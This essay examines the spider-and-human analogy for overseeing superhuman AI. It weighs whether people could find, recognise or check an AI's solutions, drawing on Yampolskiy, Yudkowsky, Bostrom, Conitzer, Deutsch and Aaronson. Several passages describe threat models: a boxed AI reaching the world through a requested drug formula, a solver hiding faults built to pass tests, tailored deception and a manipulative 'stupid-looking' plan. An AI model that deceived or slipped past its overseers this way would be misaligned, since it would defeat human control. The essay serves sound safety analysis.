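# The spider-and-human analogy for superhuman solutions, and where it breaks down

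## What the spider analogy says

The spider-and-human analogy is a thought experiment about whether people could supervise an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than themselves. A spider catches flies with a web. A person who wants a room free of flies can spray insecticide, hang flypaper or run a vacuum cleaner, and a spider has no experience that would let it conceive of these methods. Some writers on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, think people would be in the spider's position relative to a sufficiently advanced AI. They think it would solve problems by methods nobody had thought of and people would have no good way to judge.

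A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gave a stricter definition in a June 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, saying the term usually means a system superior to all humans in all domains. Tim Urban's blog Wait But Why (2015) distinguishes the speed of thinking from its quality. A chimpanzee whose brain ran thousands of times faster would still not work out how to assemble an intricate model with custom tools, and a faster spider would presumably not invent flypaper either.

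The solver is the more capable party, the one that produces a solution. It is the human in the analogy and the AI in the case the analogy models. The overseer is the person or institution that must decide whether to accept the solution. The capability gap is how much more able the solver is than the overseer at a particular task. The gap is defined by task because a large gap in chess is little evidence of the size of the gap in toxicology. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that intelligence is not a single linear quantity and that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks.

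The size of the gap also depends on which tools the overseer may use. Fridman asked Yampolskiy whether the human in the comparison has tools. Yampolskiy said he usually pictures a person with paper and a pencil, without the internet or another AI, since adding an AI to the human side "seems like cheating". Fridman thought that any tool people fully control ought to count. Yampolskiy's rule is sensible for comparing minds but poor for judging oversight, because an overseer who has a laboratory will use it.

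### The argument in standard form

With its steps laid out separately, the argument runs as follows:

1. A human can clear a room of flies by methods that a spider could neither foresee nor judge.
2. The spider fails because of the capability gap between it and the human.
3. On the problems that matter, the gap between a superintelligence and a human overseer would be at least comparable.
4. So a superintelligence would have solutions that a human overseer could neither foresee nor judge.

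The spider stands for the overseer, the human for the superintelligence, and the manufactured poisons and baited traps for strategies that no person would anticipate. Like any argument from analogy, this one supports its conclusion only to the extent that the two cases are alike in the ways that produce the result.

Few would dispute that insecticide is beyond a spider, even though spiders have venom and build traps. The claim about why the spider fails is easier to overlook and more doubtful. Besides having less general ability than a person, a spider has no language, writing, measuring instruments or anyone to consult. If it fails because it lacks those things, we can learn little from its failure about an overseer who has them, even if the solver is far more capable than the overseer.

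The comparison of gaps is a forecast. *Plenty of Room Above Us* offers some support for it by arguing that human ability "is not a natural plateau for intelligence" but an accident of factors such as how slowly neurons fire and how large a skull fits through the birth canal. That is a good reason to think greater intelligence than ours is possible, but it does not settle how far beyond us an AI would go, or whether a gap of a given size has the same effect at every level.

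### Finding, recognising and checking

The phrase "neither foresee nor judge" covers three inabilities that do not always occur together in ordinary life. Finding a solution means producing it oneself. Recognising one means seeing by inspection that it would work, once somebody shows it. Checking one means establishing by any procedure that it works, with or without understanding why.

The spider fails at all three. It would never come up with flypaper, and if it sat beside a strip of it, it would see no connection between the strip and the flies. It also cannot test whether the strip works. A person who had never seen flypaper and knew nothing about glue could hang the strip in one room, leave a similar room bare, and count the flies in both a week later.

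A combination lock shows how checking can succeed where the other two fail. Suppose a stranger gives the owner of a locked safe a nine-digit number. The owner could not have found the number and cannot tell by looking at it whether it is right, but can check it by dialing it and seeing whether the door opens.

Dialling the number tests only whether it opens the door, not whether it also sets off a silent alarm. Every check is made against a specification, the exact statement of what a solution must achieve, and the check is worthless if the specification is careless. The spider would have this problem too, because "get rid of the flies" isn't quite what it needs. Insecticide can kill spiders, a vacuum cleaner removes the web along with the flies, and a spider in a room with no flies will starve.

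The case for human oversight depends mostly on whether the overseer can check a solution. If so, it matters little that the overseer couldn't have found the solution, since that was the solver's job, or wouldn't recognise it. Otherwise, the overseer has to trust the solver or reject the solution. Some imagination is still needed, because somebody must write the specification, and that takes some idea of what could go wrong.

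Writers on the subject often move from one inability to another without justifying the step. Urban says a chimpanzee cannot build a skyscraper or even grasp that anyone built it. From this he concludes that people would never comprehend what a machine two steps above them could do, "even if the machine tried to explain it to us". He moves from being unable to find a solution to being unable to recognise one, and does not discuss whether people could check it.

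Yampolskiy made a larger inference on the podcast The Great Simplification in September 2026: "If you cannot predict what the system is capable of, you can't really verify" that it will be safe. He contrasted a tool that schedules flights with a system that does new physics. A tester can confirm that the scheduler never picks a departure later than the date the traveller has to arrive, but nobody has a similar list of checks for an invention based on unknown physics.

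This is partly right, since testers do need to know what to test for. But the person testing the scheduler needs a rule that every acceptable itinerary must satisfy, not a prediction of which flight it will choose. The physics case lacks such a rule, and whether people could write one is a separate question from whether they could have predicted the invention. Yampolskiy also wants a guarantee about everything a system will ever do, which is much more than an overseer needs to accept or reject one solution.

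### The human as the spider's opponent

The spider version of the analogy has no well-known author. The most similar published analogies use other animals, and most of them portray the more capable party as an enemy.

Yampolskiy makes the comparison with squirrels. When Fridman asked how an AI might kill people on a vast scale, Yampolskiy replied that he could only describe how he himself would do it. A superintelligence would come up with something new, which people "may not even recognize" as a possible path to the goal. He said squirrels planning to kill humans would have their own set of methods but "would never consider" the ones that humans can devise. In an April interview with Triggernometry (2026), he reversed the example so that humans were killing the squirrels: "They don't know about guns, they don't know about traps." He said such methods are outside the squirrels' "world model".

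Fridman objected to the 2024 version because he thought people could list the broad ways of causing mass death, such as cutting off power or releasing a pathogen, and prepare for each. Yampolskiy answered that the list would include only what its writer could imagine. Defenders might keep up for a while, he said, but they have to cover every weakness because an attacker needs only one. The disagreement is partly about whether a defender must foresee methods or only kinds of outcome, since a squirrel that cannot imagine a gun may still live longer by keeping away from people.

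*AGI Analogies* (2018), a short online essay, describes two cats that agree to sit still whatever happens. A person with a laser pointer gets them to break the agreement in seconds, because they chase the dot. One cat might tempt another into moving, but no cat would think of developing a laser, and the cats "won't even see it as an attack". This is a stronger claim than Yampolskiy's about guns and traps, because his squirrels only lack knowledge of the weapon beforehand, while the cats fail to recognise the method even as it works on them.

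The same essay has a second example that fits the argument less well. In it, cows got humans to feed, house and protect them by being delicious, a kind of influence nobody thinks to guard against. But no cow worked this out, and cows are less able than people. The example shows that people can fail to guard against an influence even when there is no superior mind behind it. The essay also explains the method in one paragraph, so people can at least recognise it once somebody describes it.

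Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) uses lions instead of spiders. Alexander speculates that a superintelligence might discover a pattern of buzzes and hums that leaves anyone who hears it open to command. He admits that this sounds silly, but says nuclear weapons would probably have "sounded kind of silly to lions" too. This reply removes one reason for dismissing the idea, but most ideas that sound silly are silly, and the reply gives no reason to believe this one.

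Other versions of the analogy use ants instead of a spider, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses an air conditioner whose design people of an earlier century could not have understood. On Wait But Why, Urban imagines a tarantula made far more intelligent than humans to argue that it would still not have human feelings. He is discussing what a solver would want, not whether anyone could follow its methods.

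### The human as the spider's helper

Suppose instead that the spider has asked the human to get rid of the flies. The human comes back with a can of insecticide, and the spider has to say yes or no. An overseer is in the same position. Unlike the squirrel, the overseer can judge the solution before anyone uses it.

Against a stronger opponent, the weaker side depends almost entirely on foreseeing moves, because an opponent does not submit plans for approval. Yampolskiy told Triggernometry that he could predict that a stronger system would beat him at chess, but not which moves it would make. Even a beginner can check a checkmate against the rules, but by then the game is over. An overseer who is given a proposal can take time over it, ask for reasons, test it on a small scale, or refuse it. How much these options help depends on whether the overseer can check the proposal, so the analogy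 bears on oversight when the stronger system is a helper.

Alexander's FAQ also includes a helper. Cautious researchers seal a superintelligence in a cave with no internet connection and let it talk only to trained experts. The arrangement may be safe, but it is useless until somebody asks for something, such as a cure for cancer. Alexander argues that such a request lets the system affect the world outside, because people will manufacture whatever compound it names and give it to millions of patients. He considers this an obvious security flaw. It would be one if people went straight from the formula to mass treatment, but he leaves out the laboratory work and patient trials that normally come in between. Those tests might or might not catch a harm that the solver had carefully hidden, but the spider has nothing like them.

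An overseer could also skip the checking and trust a solver that knows better. Yampolskiy seems right to say that a person who hands decisions to a smarter adviser is no longer in control, even if the decisions turn out well.

A solver meant to help may also turn out to be an opponent. Urban retells Bostrom's fable about sparrows who decide to adopt a baby owl so that it will help and protect them once it grows up, though a few of them protest. An overseer may be unable to tell whether a solver is a helper or an opponent. This makes checking harder, because a test that catches an honest solver's mistakes may miss a fault that a dishonest solver has designed to pass it.

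Yampolskiy accepts superhuman helpers of a restricted kind. He told Triggernometry that people could build a "superintelligent cancer curing AI", one disease at a time, with a human deciding when to use it, and he cited protein folding as a success of this sort. He objects to general systems that make their own decisions. The capability gap at a task like curing cancer could be enormous, so despite his squirrel example, he does not hold that a large gap at one task puts every solution to it out of human reach.

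## The case that we would stand where the spider stands

People who expect a superintelligence to be as far ahead of us as we are ahead of spiders often begin by comparing species. On Wait But Why, Urban draws intelligence as a staircase with different animals on different steps. He puts a slightly superintelligent machine two steps above humans and says its lead over us would be as large as our lead over chimpanzees. He says a machine near the top would be to us as we are to ants, and could spend years trying to teach us the simplest part of what it knew without succeeding. He expects a real superintelligence to be far above the staircase, because the smarter a machine gets, the faster it can make itself smarter.

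But the staircase is only a drawing whose steps nobody has measured, and Urban's own account of chimpanzees gives some reason to doubt that equal steps have equal effects. He says humans are ahead because their brains have modules for language, long-term planning and abstract reasoning that chimpanzee brains lack. If so, a machine two steps up would leave us as baffled as chimpanzees only if it had some further ability as important as these, and the staircase gives no reason to think such an ability exists.

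In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as a system "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". He says its intelligence would be at least as superior to ours as ours is to that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. He argues that neither speed nor numbers fully explains humans' lead over other animals. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than human ones, ants live in large and orderly societies, and chimpanzees and dolphins stay far behind even after people train them intensively. But small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have many of the abilities that set humans apart. Bostrom concludes that much of the lead comes from particular features of the human brain.

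Bostrom finds similar evidence within our species. People with congenital amusia cannot hum or recognise a simple tune, though they function normally in most other ways. Hearing a melody therefore seems to need special circuitry as well as general intelligence. So there may be talents that no human has. He thinks that a new set of mental modules as useful as those for language would make us superintelligent.

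This is a good argument that such talents are possible, but it does not identify one. Amusia also shows how far a person can get without the talent. Someone with amusia could use an electronic tuner to check whether a singer hit the written notes, but would have trouble telling whether the song was good.

Bostrom suggests that a quality superintelligence might be needed for problems that have many interdependent parts and do not allow "independently verifiable solution steps". Engineers can build a space shuttle together because each team can work on its own component. An office full of hack writers probably couldn't produce *In Search of Lost Time* that way, and Bostrom suspects that some strategic thinking and some scientific breakthroughs are similar. He is writing about who could find a solution, but reviewers divide up their work too, so a solution that can't be split into independent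 parts would also be harder to check. Reviewers might still be able to test the whole solution at once, as with a strip of flypaper.

He also separates what a mind can do directly from its indirect reach, which is what it could do by first building better tools or better minds. If people can eventually build a superintelligence, they have the same indirect reach as it does, while a spider has almost none.

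### Unpredictable moves and rich domains

Yudkowsky's argument begins with Vingean unpredictability and does not depend on ranking species. The idea is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to sell a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) explains the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So when its programmers built a program that played better than they did, they gave up the ability to predict its exact moves.

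They still knew that it would try to win. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, the reference site where Yudkowsky published his, illustrates this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The observer would then make the same forecast of the next move for both players, but very different forecasts of the result. A move that the observer thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, Deep Blue has probably seen something good that the observer missed. The article explicitly rejects the view that we can know nothing about minds smarter than our own, whereas Urban says there is no way to know what a superintelligence will do.

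Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns the idea into a short proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions. The proof assumes that whoever can predict a mind is as smart as that mind. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* questions that assumption by asking whether somebody could work through Deep Blue's computations by hand. That person would know every move in advance without being any good at chess. Nobody could do this fast enough for it to be useful, but the objection shows that by following a procedure, a person can get results they could not get by thinking.

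The Alignment Forum's *rich domain* calls a domain rich, relative to us, if we cannot search it for all the best strategies and cannot easily use its known workings to rule things out. Tic-tac-toe, considered purely as a game, is not rich, because anyone who knows the basic strategy can at least draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Chess between two people in a room is rich, because the players can also act outside the rules. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists bribing the referee, drugging the opponent and switching the pieces while nobody is looking. The article argues that nearly every real problem is set in a rich domain because most things in the world affect many other things.

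A solver that outperforms people in a rich domain will probably use options they never considered. Yudkowsky calls such a solver cognitively uncontainable, meaning that we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds. The term is relative to a domain. A novice playing against a strong chess program cannot imagine every strategy it might use, but knows it won't knock over the board.

Surprise alone is weak evidence of a large capability gap. Yudkowsky points out that a system less competent than people overall can still surprise them by searching where they have difficulty looking. A well-known example is an evolutionary algorithm, a program that nobody would call a superior mind. It improves designs by trial and selection, and it arrived at a clock circuit by forming its transistors into a radio.

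The last step in the argument is that people may not know all of a domain's rules, which is more likely in rich domains, according to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*. A solver that has learned the unknown rules can use them, and people might then fail to recognise its solution even if they were shown it beforehand, which is called strong cognitive uncontainability.

### The 11th-century reader and the air conditioner

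Yudkowsky's example is a person in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. Running cool water from a nearby river over surfaces would make sense to this person, but a sketch of an air conditioner would not. A companion entry on the forum LessWrong, which uses the 10th century, adds that even someone who happened to imagine the exact blueprint wouldn't expect it to work, because they wouldn't know how pressure relates to temperature or how electricity can drive a compressor.

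The entry argues mainly from history that we should expect this to happen to us. People in the 10th century could not have predicted the limits of what people in the 20th century would do, even though both were human, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the real laws of nature. As a counterargument, the entry says chemistry is so well understood that we can be confident no mind, however smart, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. An overseer can therefore reject some proposals without following the reasoning behind them.

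The medieval reader is a poor stand-in for the spider because the reader only lacks facts that a present-day teenager, with much the same kind of brain, learns at school. Yudkowsky's wording also includes the conditions that nobody runs the air conditioner and nobody explains how it works. If someone ran it, the reader could test it by comparing two rooms, as with the flypaper. If someone explained it, the reader could learn about gases and pressure and confirm some of the explanation with simple experiments. Neither change would help a spider. The example shows that a capable person can fail to recognise a good solution from a sketch, but not that the person would be unable to check one.

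Some of the argument survives. A reader who runs the machine learns that it cools the room, but not what else it does. Engineers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants partly because they were neither flammable nor very poisonous, and chemists took decades to realise that these compounds damage the ozone layer. Some solutions also can't be tested before everyone is committed to them. If the solution is an organism that would spread across the world once released, the overseer must again judge it from the sketch. Yudkowsky has gone further and claimed that people could not check any AI output powerful enough to be decisive. Whether he is right depends on how much easier it is to check a solution than to find one.

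Teaching has limits too, because it takes time and the only available teacher may be the solver whose proposal the overseer is supposed to judge. The overseer can test some of the lessons, but an overseer who must learn several centuries' worth of physics before making a decision will have to take a lot of it on trust.

The LessWrong entry leaves open the most important question, which is whether a superintelligence will have powers that it cannot explain to us even after we have seen them at work, as with a chimpanzee encountering an air conditioner. That would put us in the spider's position. The example of the medieval reader is little help here, because that reader could have learned what he did not understand. Some philosophers and scientists think humans can learn to understand anything that can be understood. If they are right, a superintelligence will have no such powers.

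### Solutions that do not come apart

A solution can also be hard to follow even when we have all the facts. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces the way people think to three constraints: limited time to learn, a single brain with a fixed capacity for computation, and no way to copy the contents of one brain into another.

People divide problems into subgoals because their computation is limited. Somebody planning a long journey first works out how to reach the airport, because planning every step to the final destination would be too much. Griffiths argues that subgoals, though very common in human thought, are only a way to save computation and not a necessary part of intelligence, and that a solver with enough computation could plan straight through to the end. He thinks this is why Go experts have found some moves by AI systems alien.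 The systems choose a move because it is likely to give a small advantage many moves later, whether or not it serves a nearer goal that a person could name.

He illustrates this with the Rubik's cube. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves. They memorise from a few dozen to a few hundred sequences and aim for intermediate goals, such as completing one side. No position needs more than 20 moves, but the shortest solutions have little structure, and Griffiths describes them as entries in a gigantic lookup table. The human method takes longer to carry out but fits in a short booklet. A person given one of the 20-move solutions can't see halfway through what the moves are achieving, but can make them all and check that the cube is solved.

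Chess endgame tablebases are a more extreme case. A tablebase is a database that gives the result, with perfect play, of every position with a certain set of pieces. The program that builds it works backwards from every checkmate, finding the positions from which a player can force mate in one move, then in two, and so on. One tablebase contains a position in which a king, rook and knight face a king and two knights, and the stronger side can force a win in 262 moves. For most of the game, the pieces seem to move aimlessly. A grandmaster who plays through the moves understands them little better than a beginner does, and can't divide them into stages or say what any one of them is for.

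The objection to the air conditioner example doesn't apply to the tablebase. A chess player already knows all the rules, so there is no equivalent of a missing law of physics to teach. A fuller explanation could only add the variations showing that every other defence loses at least as quickly, and there are too many for anyone to remember. Bostrom says human working memory holds only four or five chunks of information at a time, so people can follow a long argument only if it divides into manageable pieces.

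The moves are still correct, and people have good reason to believe so. Each entry in the table has to agree with the entries one move away, so a second program can check them all. The overseer has to trust the program and the computer, but does not have to understand the strategy. This works because chess has exact rules and, with so few pieces, a manageable number of positions. LessWrong's *logical game* accordingly says that chess is not a rich domain when its rules are the only laws.

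The air conditioner and the tablebase each support half of the spider argument. The air conditioner works in the open world, where the rules are partly unknown, but somebody could explain it. Nobody can explain the tablebase's 262 moves in a way a person could understand, but they belong to a closed game that a program can check. An overseer would have serious trouble with a solution that applied to the open world and that nobody could explain, such as a national economic plan whose thousands of measures made sense only together.

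Griffiths's account gives some reason to doubt that such solutions would be common. A solver can do without subgoals only if it has enough computation to plan all the way to the end. A machine can do that for a chess position with six pieces, but not for a national economy, even if it is vastly faster than a brain. A superintelligence would presumably have to break such a problem into parts, as we do. Its parts might be much larger than ours, and some might be too large for a person to follow, but reviewers could start with the others.

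### Plans that look stupid

Flypaper is advanced technology to the spider, as an air conditioner is to the medieval reader. But King (2023) argues in *The way AGI wins could look very stupid* that a superhuman AI's winning plan might not look advanced at all. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the broad abilities of a person.) King says chess computers valued the pieces roughly as people had since the 18th century, found no new openings and generally made ugly moves, but won anyway.

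King's example plan begins with a phone call offering free mayonnaise and ends with the person who answered it breaking into a Mexican armoury as a member of a mayonnaise cult. Humans could carry out every step. They don't try it because it seems stupid, and it probably is. But a great many plans look stupid, and a solver that predicted people's reactions well enough could pick out one that works.

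An overseer would understand every step of a plan like this and still be unable to tell whether it would succeed. This failure to recognise a solution can occur without unknown physics or 262 inscrutable moves.

The evidence from chess is thin. One reply to King's essay says that older programs made ugly moves because of their limitations and won by calculating further than any human, while AlphaZero, a later program, plays beautiful games. Another reply supports King with speedruns, in which expert players finish a video game as fast as possible by doing things that look insane to a casual player. A third points out that such tricks usually take many attempts on a perfect copy of the game. This objection seems strong, because a solver has no perfect copy of a human society to practise on and would have to try parts of its plan on real people, some of whom might notice.

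If King is even partly right, an overseer should not rely on whether a plan sounds sensible. Most plans that sound stupid are stupid, so an overseer who rejects them all will usually be right, but may reject the best plan available.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) tries to show, with two claims, that some solutions must be beyond human understanding. The first, unexplainability, is that for certain decisions no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. The second, incomprehensibility, is that no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation of certain decisions.

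He starts with an AI that approves or refuses mortgages by weighing a hundred facts about each applicant. If it reports all hundred facts and the weights in its network, nobody learns anything useful. If it reports only the two most important facts, the explanation is inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed. He then compares explaining a decision to compressing a file without losing information, and uses a theorem that no method can shorten every string of a given length and still tell them all apart. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one.

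The theorem is proved, but Yampolskiy assumes the connection with AI. The theorem shows that some strings cannot be compressed, not that the record of any particular decision is one of them. He also assumes that an explanation must preserve everything relevant about how the system reached its decision. Elsewhere in the same paper, he says that an ideal explanation is a proof that the decision is correct, and gives the example of a chess program that explains a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. That explanation leaves out the program's inner workings, but it is what an overseer would want. Yampolskiy's argument is stronger when he adds that such proofs can be too long for anyone to survey, as with the 262 moves.

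An AI could restrict itself to decisions it can explain. Yampolskiy thinks it should not, because it would no longer be making the best decision, which might affect safety. Many overseers would probably accept a slightly worse plan if they could follow it.

Yampolskiy's argument for incomprehensibility borrows two more results. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system of a certain kind that is strong enough for arithmetic has true statements that are unprovable in it. Yampolskiy pairs decisions with mathematical statements and explanations with proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. But he concedes that the pairing need not preserve what the decisions are about, so the unprovable statements may have nothing to do with mortgages or medicines. Also, if a statement has no proof in a system, a superintelligence can't prove it in that system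 either.

The other result comes from the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks simple computing machines by the patterns they can recognise. Weaker machines provably cannot recognise some patterns that stronger ones can. Yampolskiy says people would be like the weaker machines next to a superintelligence. He grants that this holds only in practice, since a person with unlimited time would not be in a lower class, and that a superintelligence would not have infinite memory. His claim about people therefore rests on his estimate of how large the gap would be, and the mathematics does not prove it.

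The remaining steps are assumptions about intelligence. Yampolskiy predicts that people will be unable to understand concepts that require an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever tested that high. This assumes that each concept has a minimum IQ that teaching, notation, and computers can't lower. He also compares us to a five-year-old who asks where babies come from and hears about a seed and an egg instead of DNA. This account is very simplified but roughly true, and a simplified account is sometimes enough to make a decision.

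His warning about deception doesn't depend on any of these proofs. A capable system could tailor a convincing lie to the listener's abilities. People who got used to accepting its answers without explanation would not be able to tell if it began to give wrong or manipulative ones.

### Humans who work for ants

Even an obedient solver could cause trouble if the gap were as large as the analogy supposes. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, imagines that ants have somehow got humans to do what ants want, as the ants understand it. He asks what we could sensibly tell an obedient superintelligence to do if its best options were beyond anything we could have thought of. He answers with seven short memoirs by humans who serve ants under different arrangements.

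Several of the arrangements limit the humans to things ants can grasp. In one, the humans build bridges and spear anteaters, never develop science, and don't know what to do when a disease kills the ants in large numbers. In another, they study disease in their spare time and identify the fungus responsible, but keep doing the same work while the colonies collapse. In a third, they may only give the ants information. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but cannot explain infection. In a fourth, they may act on their own theories, provided the ants would recognise the action. They steer infected ants away from the colony, but may not develop an antifungal because it is too far beyond what ants could understand, and many colonies die.

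Giving the humans more freedom leads to other problems. In one memoir, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms, release the animals beside the colonies and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before the humans kill it. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they cannot form the idea of an anteater farm. In another, the ant hill and other parts of the ants' surroundings are sacred, so the humans may not alter them but may otherwise act as they see fit. The humans fill other planets with laboratories devoted to the ants' safety, while the ants stay on Earth forever because moving them would violate the concept of an ant hill. The ants might have liked to spread to other planets in slightly different hills, but the humans are not allowed to offer them that choice.

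In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans do. It decides that some of them would like to travel at nearly the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because ants that could understand such a choice would no longer be the same ants. If the council gave up and maximised ant pleasure minus ant pain, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for ants.

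Conitzer finds none of the seven arrangements fully satisfactory. Rules that the ants can understand exclude the antifungal, while looser rules also allow the anteater farm, which the ants cannot tell apart from real help. He grants that some people might settle for one of the more restrictive arrangements and accept losing help like the antifungal.

The ants don't test anything in any of the memoirs. This is fair to ants, since real ones could not treat ten colonies with the antifungal, leave ten others alone and count the survivors. Human overseers could run that test without knowing what a fungus is. The memoirs are persuasive about what would follow from a gap as wide as the one between humans and ants, but Conitzer assumes that gap.

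He does consider that AI might not get that far beyond us. It might understand every subject only as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study, in which case people could still usefully weigh in on decisions. He thinks human intelligence is unlikely to be close to a natural maximum, given how recently humans appeared. He finds it more plausible that language, culture and some help from AI will keep extending what people can understand, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that nothing important lies beyond their reach. His evidence is that people still have little intuitive feel for quantum physics, a century after it was developed. But physicists have used it throughout that century to make predictions and have tested them in the laboratory.

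## The case that humans have crossed a threshold

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, replies in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that this cannot be so. He thinks people can find and understand the explanation of anything that has one, and so calls them universal explainers. The forum post *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* quotes his answer at length.

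On this view, humans differ in kind from spiders because humans create explanations, and nothing could surpass humans in the same way. A superintelligence might think far faster than we do and remember far more, but it could not have an idea that we were unable to learn. If Deutsch is right, the spider analogy fails at its third step, the forecast that the gap between a superintelligence and us would be comparable to the gap between us and spiders.

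### Deutsch's answer to Rees

Deutsch asks what Rees means by the capacity of a brain. If Rees means speed and memory, people can make up for a shortage with equipment, as they have for centuries with pencil and paper. Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." If Rees means some quality that no equipment could supply, then Deutsch thinks he is claiming that part of the world has no explanation. Deutsch considers this an appeal to the supernatural, and sees accepting a realm that only superhumans could explain as no better than believing the Greek myths.

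Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch* also considers whether a superior mind might have special hardware for concepts that we lack. Bostrom's example of people who cannot hear a tune suggests something like this. Deutsch answers that such hardware could only be another computer, connected to the rest of the brain by electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device that sent the same signals would do the same job, so people could add it to their own brains. People may be able to do this in the distant future, but that doesn't help an overseer who must make a decision next week with an ordinary brain.

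Patel objected that many people seem unable to learn what others can. More than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, meaning they could not total a bank deposit slip or find the expiry date on a driving licence. Patel asked whether these adults could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said that in so many people the cause had to be software, meaning what they have learned and what they want to learn. An acquaintance of his would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work, while some of Deutsch's own relatives, forced to emigrate, quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Patel thought it simpler to suppose that some people have less cognitive power, and pointed out that identical twins raised apart get very similar IQ scores. Deutsch replied that some unmeasured cause, such as how adults treat children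 with a certain appearance, might explain the similarity.

That reply is hard to test, and oversight does not depend on whether it is right, since an institution can choose its reviewers. But most of those adults had spent years at school, so the literacy figures are a reason to be cautious about arguments based on what people could do in principle.

Deutsch concedes that no experiment could refute his theory. But he argues that anyone who claims that something is forever beyond human understanding should explain why, and that nobody has a good explanation. Mathematicians have proved that some propositions are undecidable, but he thinks even that would not stop physicists. If a law of nature contained a function that nobody could evaluate, they could still write the function down and study its properties. A critic in the forum discussion answers that if there were an idea no human could think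 of, we would not notice it was missing, so our successes so far cannot show that we are universal. Deutsch seems right that Rees has not explained why some truths should be beyond us, but the critic also seems right that Deutsch cannot rule out such truths.

### Pencil, paper and a list of rules

Universality has a more exact meaning in the theory of computation. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one at a time, by following a fixed table of rules. He modelled it on a clerk doing sums, who looks at a symbol, remembers which stage of the work she has reached, looks up what to do, writes something and moves on. Turing proved that one such machine can imitate any other if somebody writes the other machine's rules on its tape. Computer scientists generally accept the Church–Turing thesis, which says that such a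 machine can compute anything a step-by-step procedure can.

A person who can look up a rule and write a symbol can therefore do whatever a computer can, given enough time and paper. In the late 1940s, Turing and his colleague David Champernowne designed a chess program that the machines of the day could not run. PYMNTS's *Chess Learns to Live With Its Robot Overlords* (2026) recounts that a person could still execute it by hand, very slowly.

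Simpler machines fall short of this. A finite automaton, for example, has a fixed number of internal states and nothing to write on. If it has to decide whether a string of letters contains as many As as Bs, it will lose count once the string is long enough. With a tape to keep a tally on, it could keep count however long the string was. With the right table of rules, it could also do anything else a computer can. Further improvements would make it faster but wouldn't let it compute anything new.

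In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson applies this to minds. He has "real trouble" with the idea that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. The same intuition, he says, would lead us to expect models of computation as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond finite automata, and we know that is mistaken. Above a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other, and they differ only in speed. If superhuman minds are only faster, we could still understand their history by "playing it in extreme slow motion".

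Aaronson guessed when he wrote this that human-level AI was many centuries away. He has since said that his views on AI risk have evolved, but the argument about a ceiling does not depend on when human-level AI arrives.

### What "given time" leaves out

Aaronson conjectures that a reasonably intelligent person could understand any physically possible AI perfectly well if it ran slower by some constant factor, which might be something like 10<sup>20</sup>. At that rate, following one second of the AI's thinking would take about three trillion years, more than 200 times the age of the universe.

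Memory raises the same difficulty. One critic of Deutsch in the forum discussion points out that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal. A finite mind can hold only theories up to a certain size, so its limited memory also limits which ideas it can have. Another participant replies that people can make more memory whenever they need it. People can add storage this way, but somebody still has to read what is stored.

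A different objection is that people can follow steps without understanding them. One commenter says that with an endless notebook he could probably compute a certain value of the Ackermann function, which grows so quickly that nobody could write the number out in full. He still could not fit the result into any picture of the world. Another says that at kindergarten age he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic correctly, but he would have had no idea why he was doing it and could not have worked out a rule again if he had forgotten it.

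The argument from computation may also prove too much. An immortal dog, trained to press the right levers in the right order, could in principle run a program that does calculus. Few people would say the dog understood calculus or was our equal in everything but speed.

Deutsch has a reply, because he distinguishes computing from explaining. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone could make the intricate changes to its neurons needed to install one. He therefore thinks apes mainly lack the program that creates explanations, which the lever-pressing dog also lacks. But this reply can't rely on Turing's mathematics, because Turing proved a theorem about machines that follow rules, and nobody has proved a similar one about minds that explain things. Deutsch says his view that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer is a guess.

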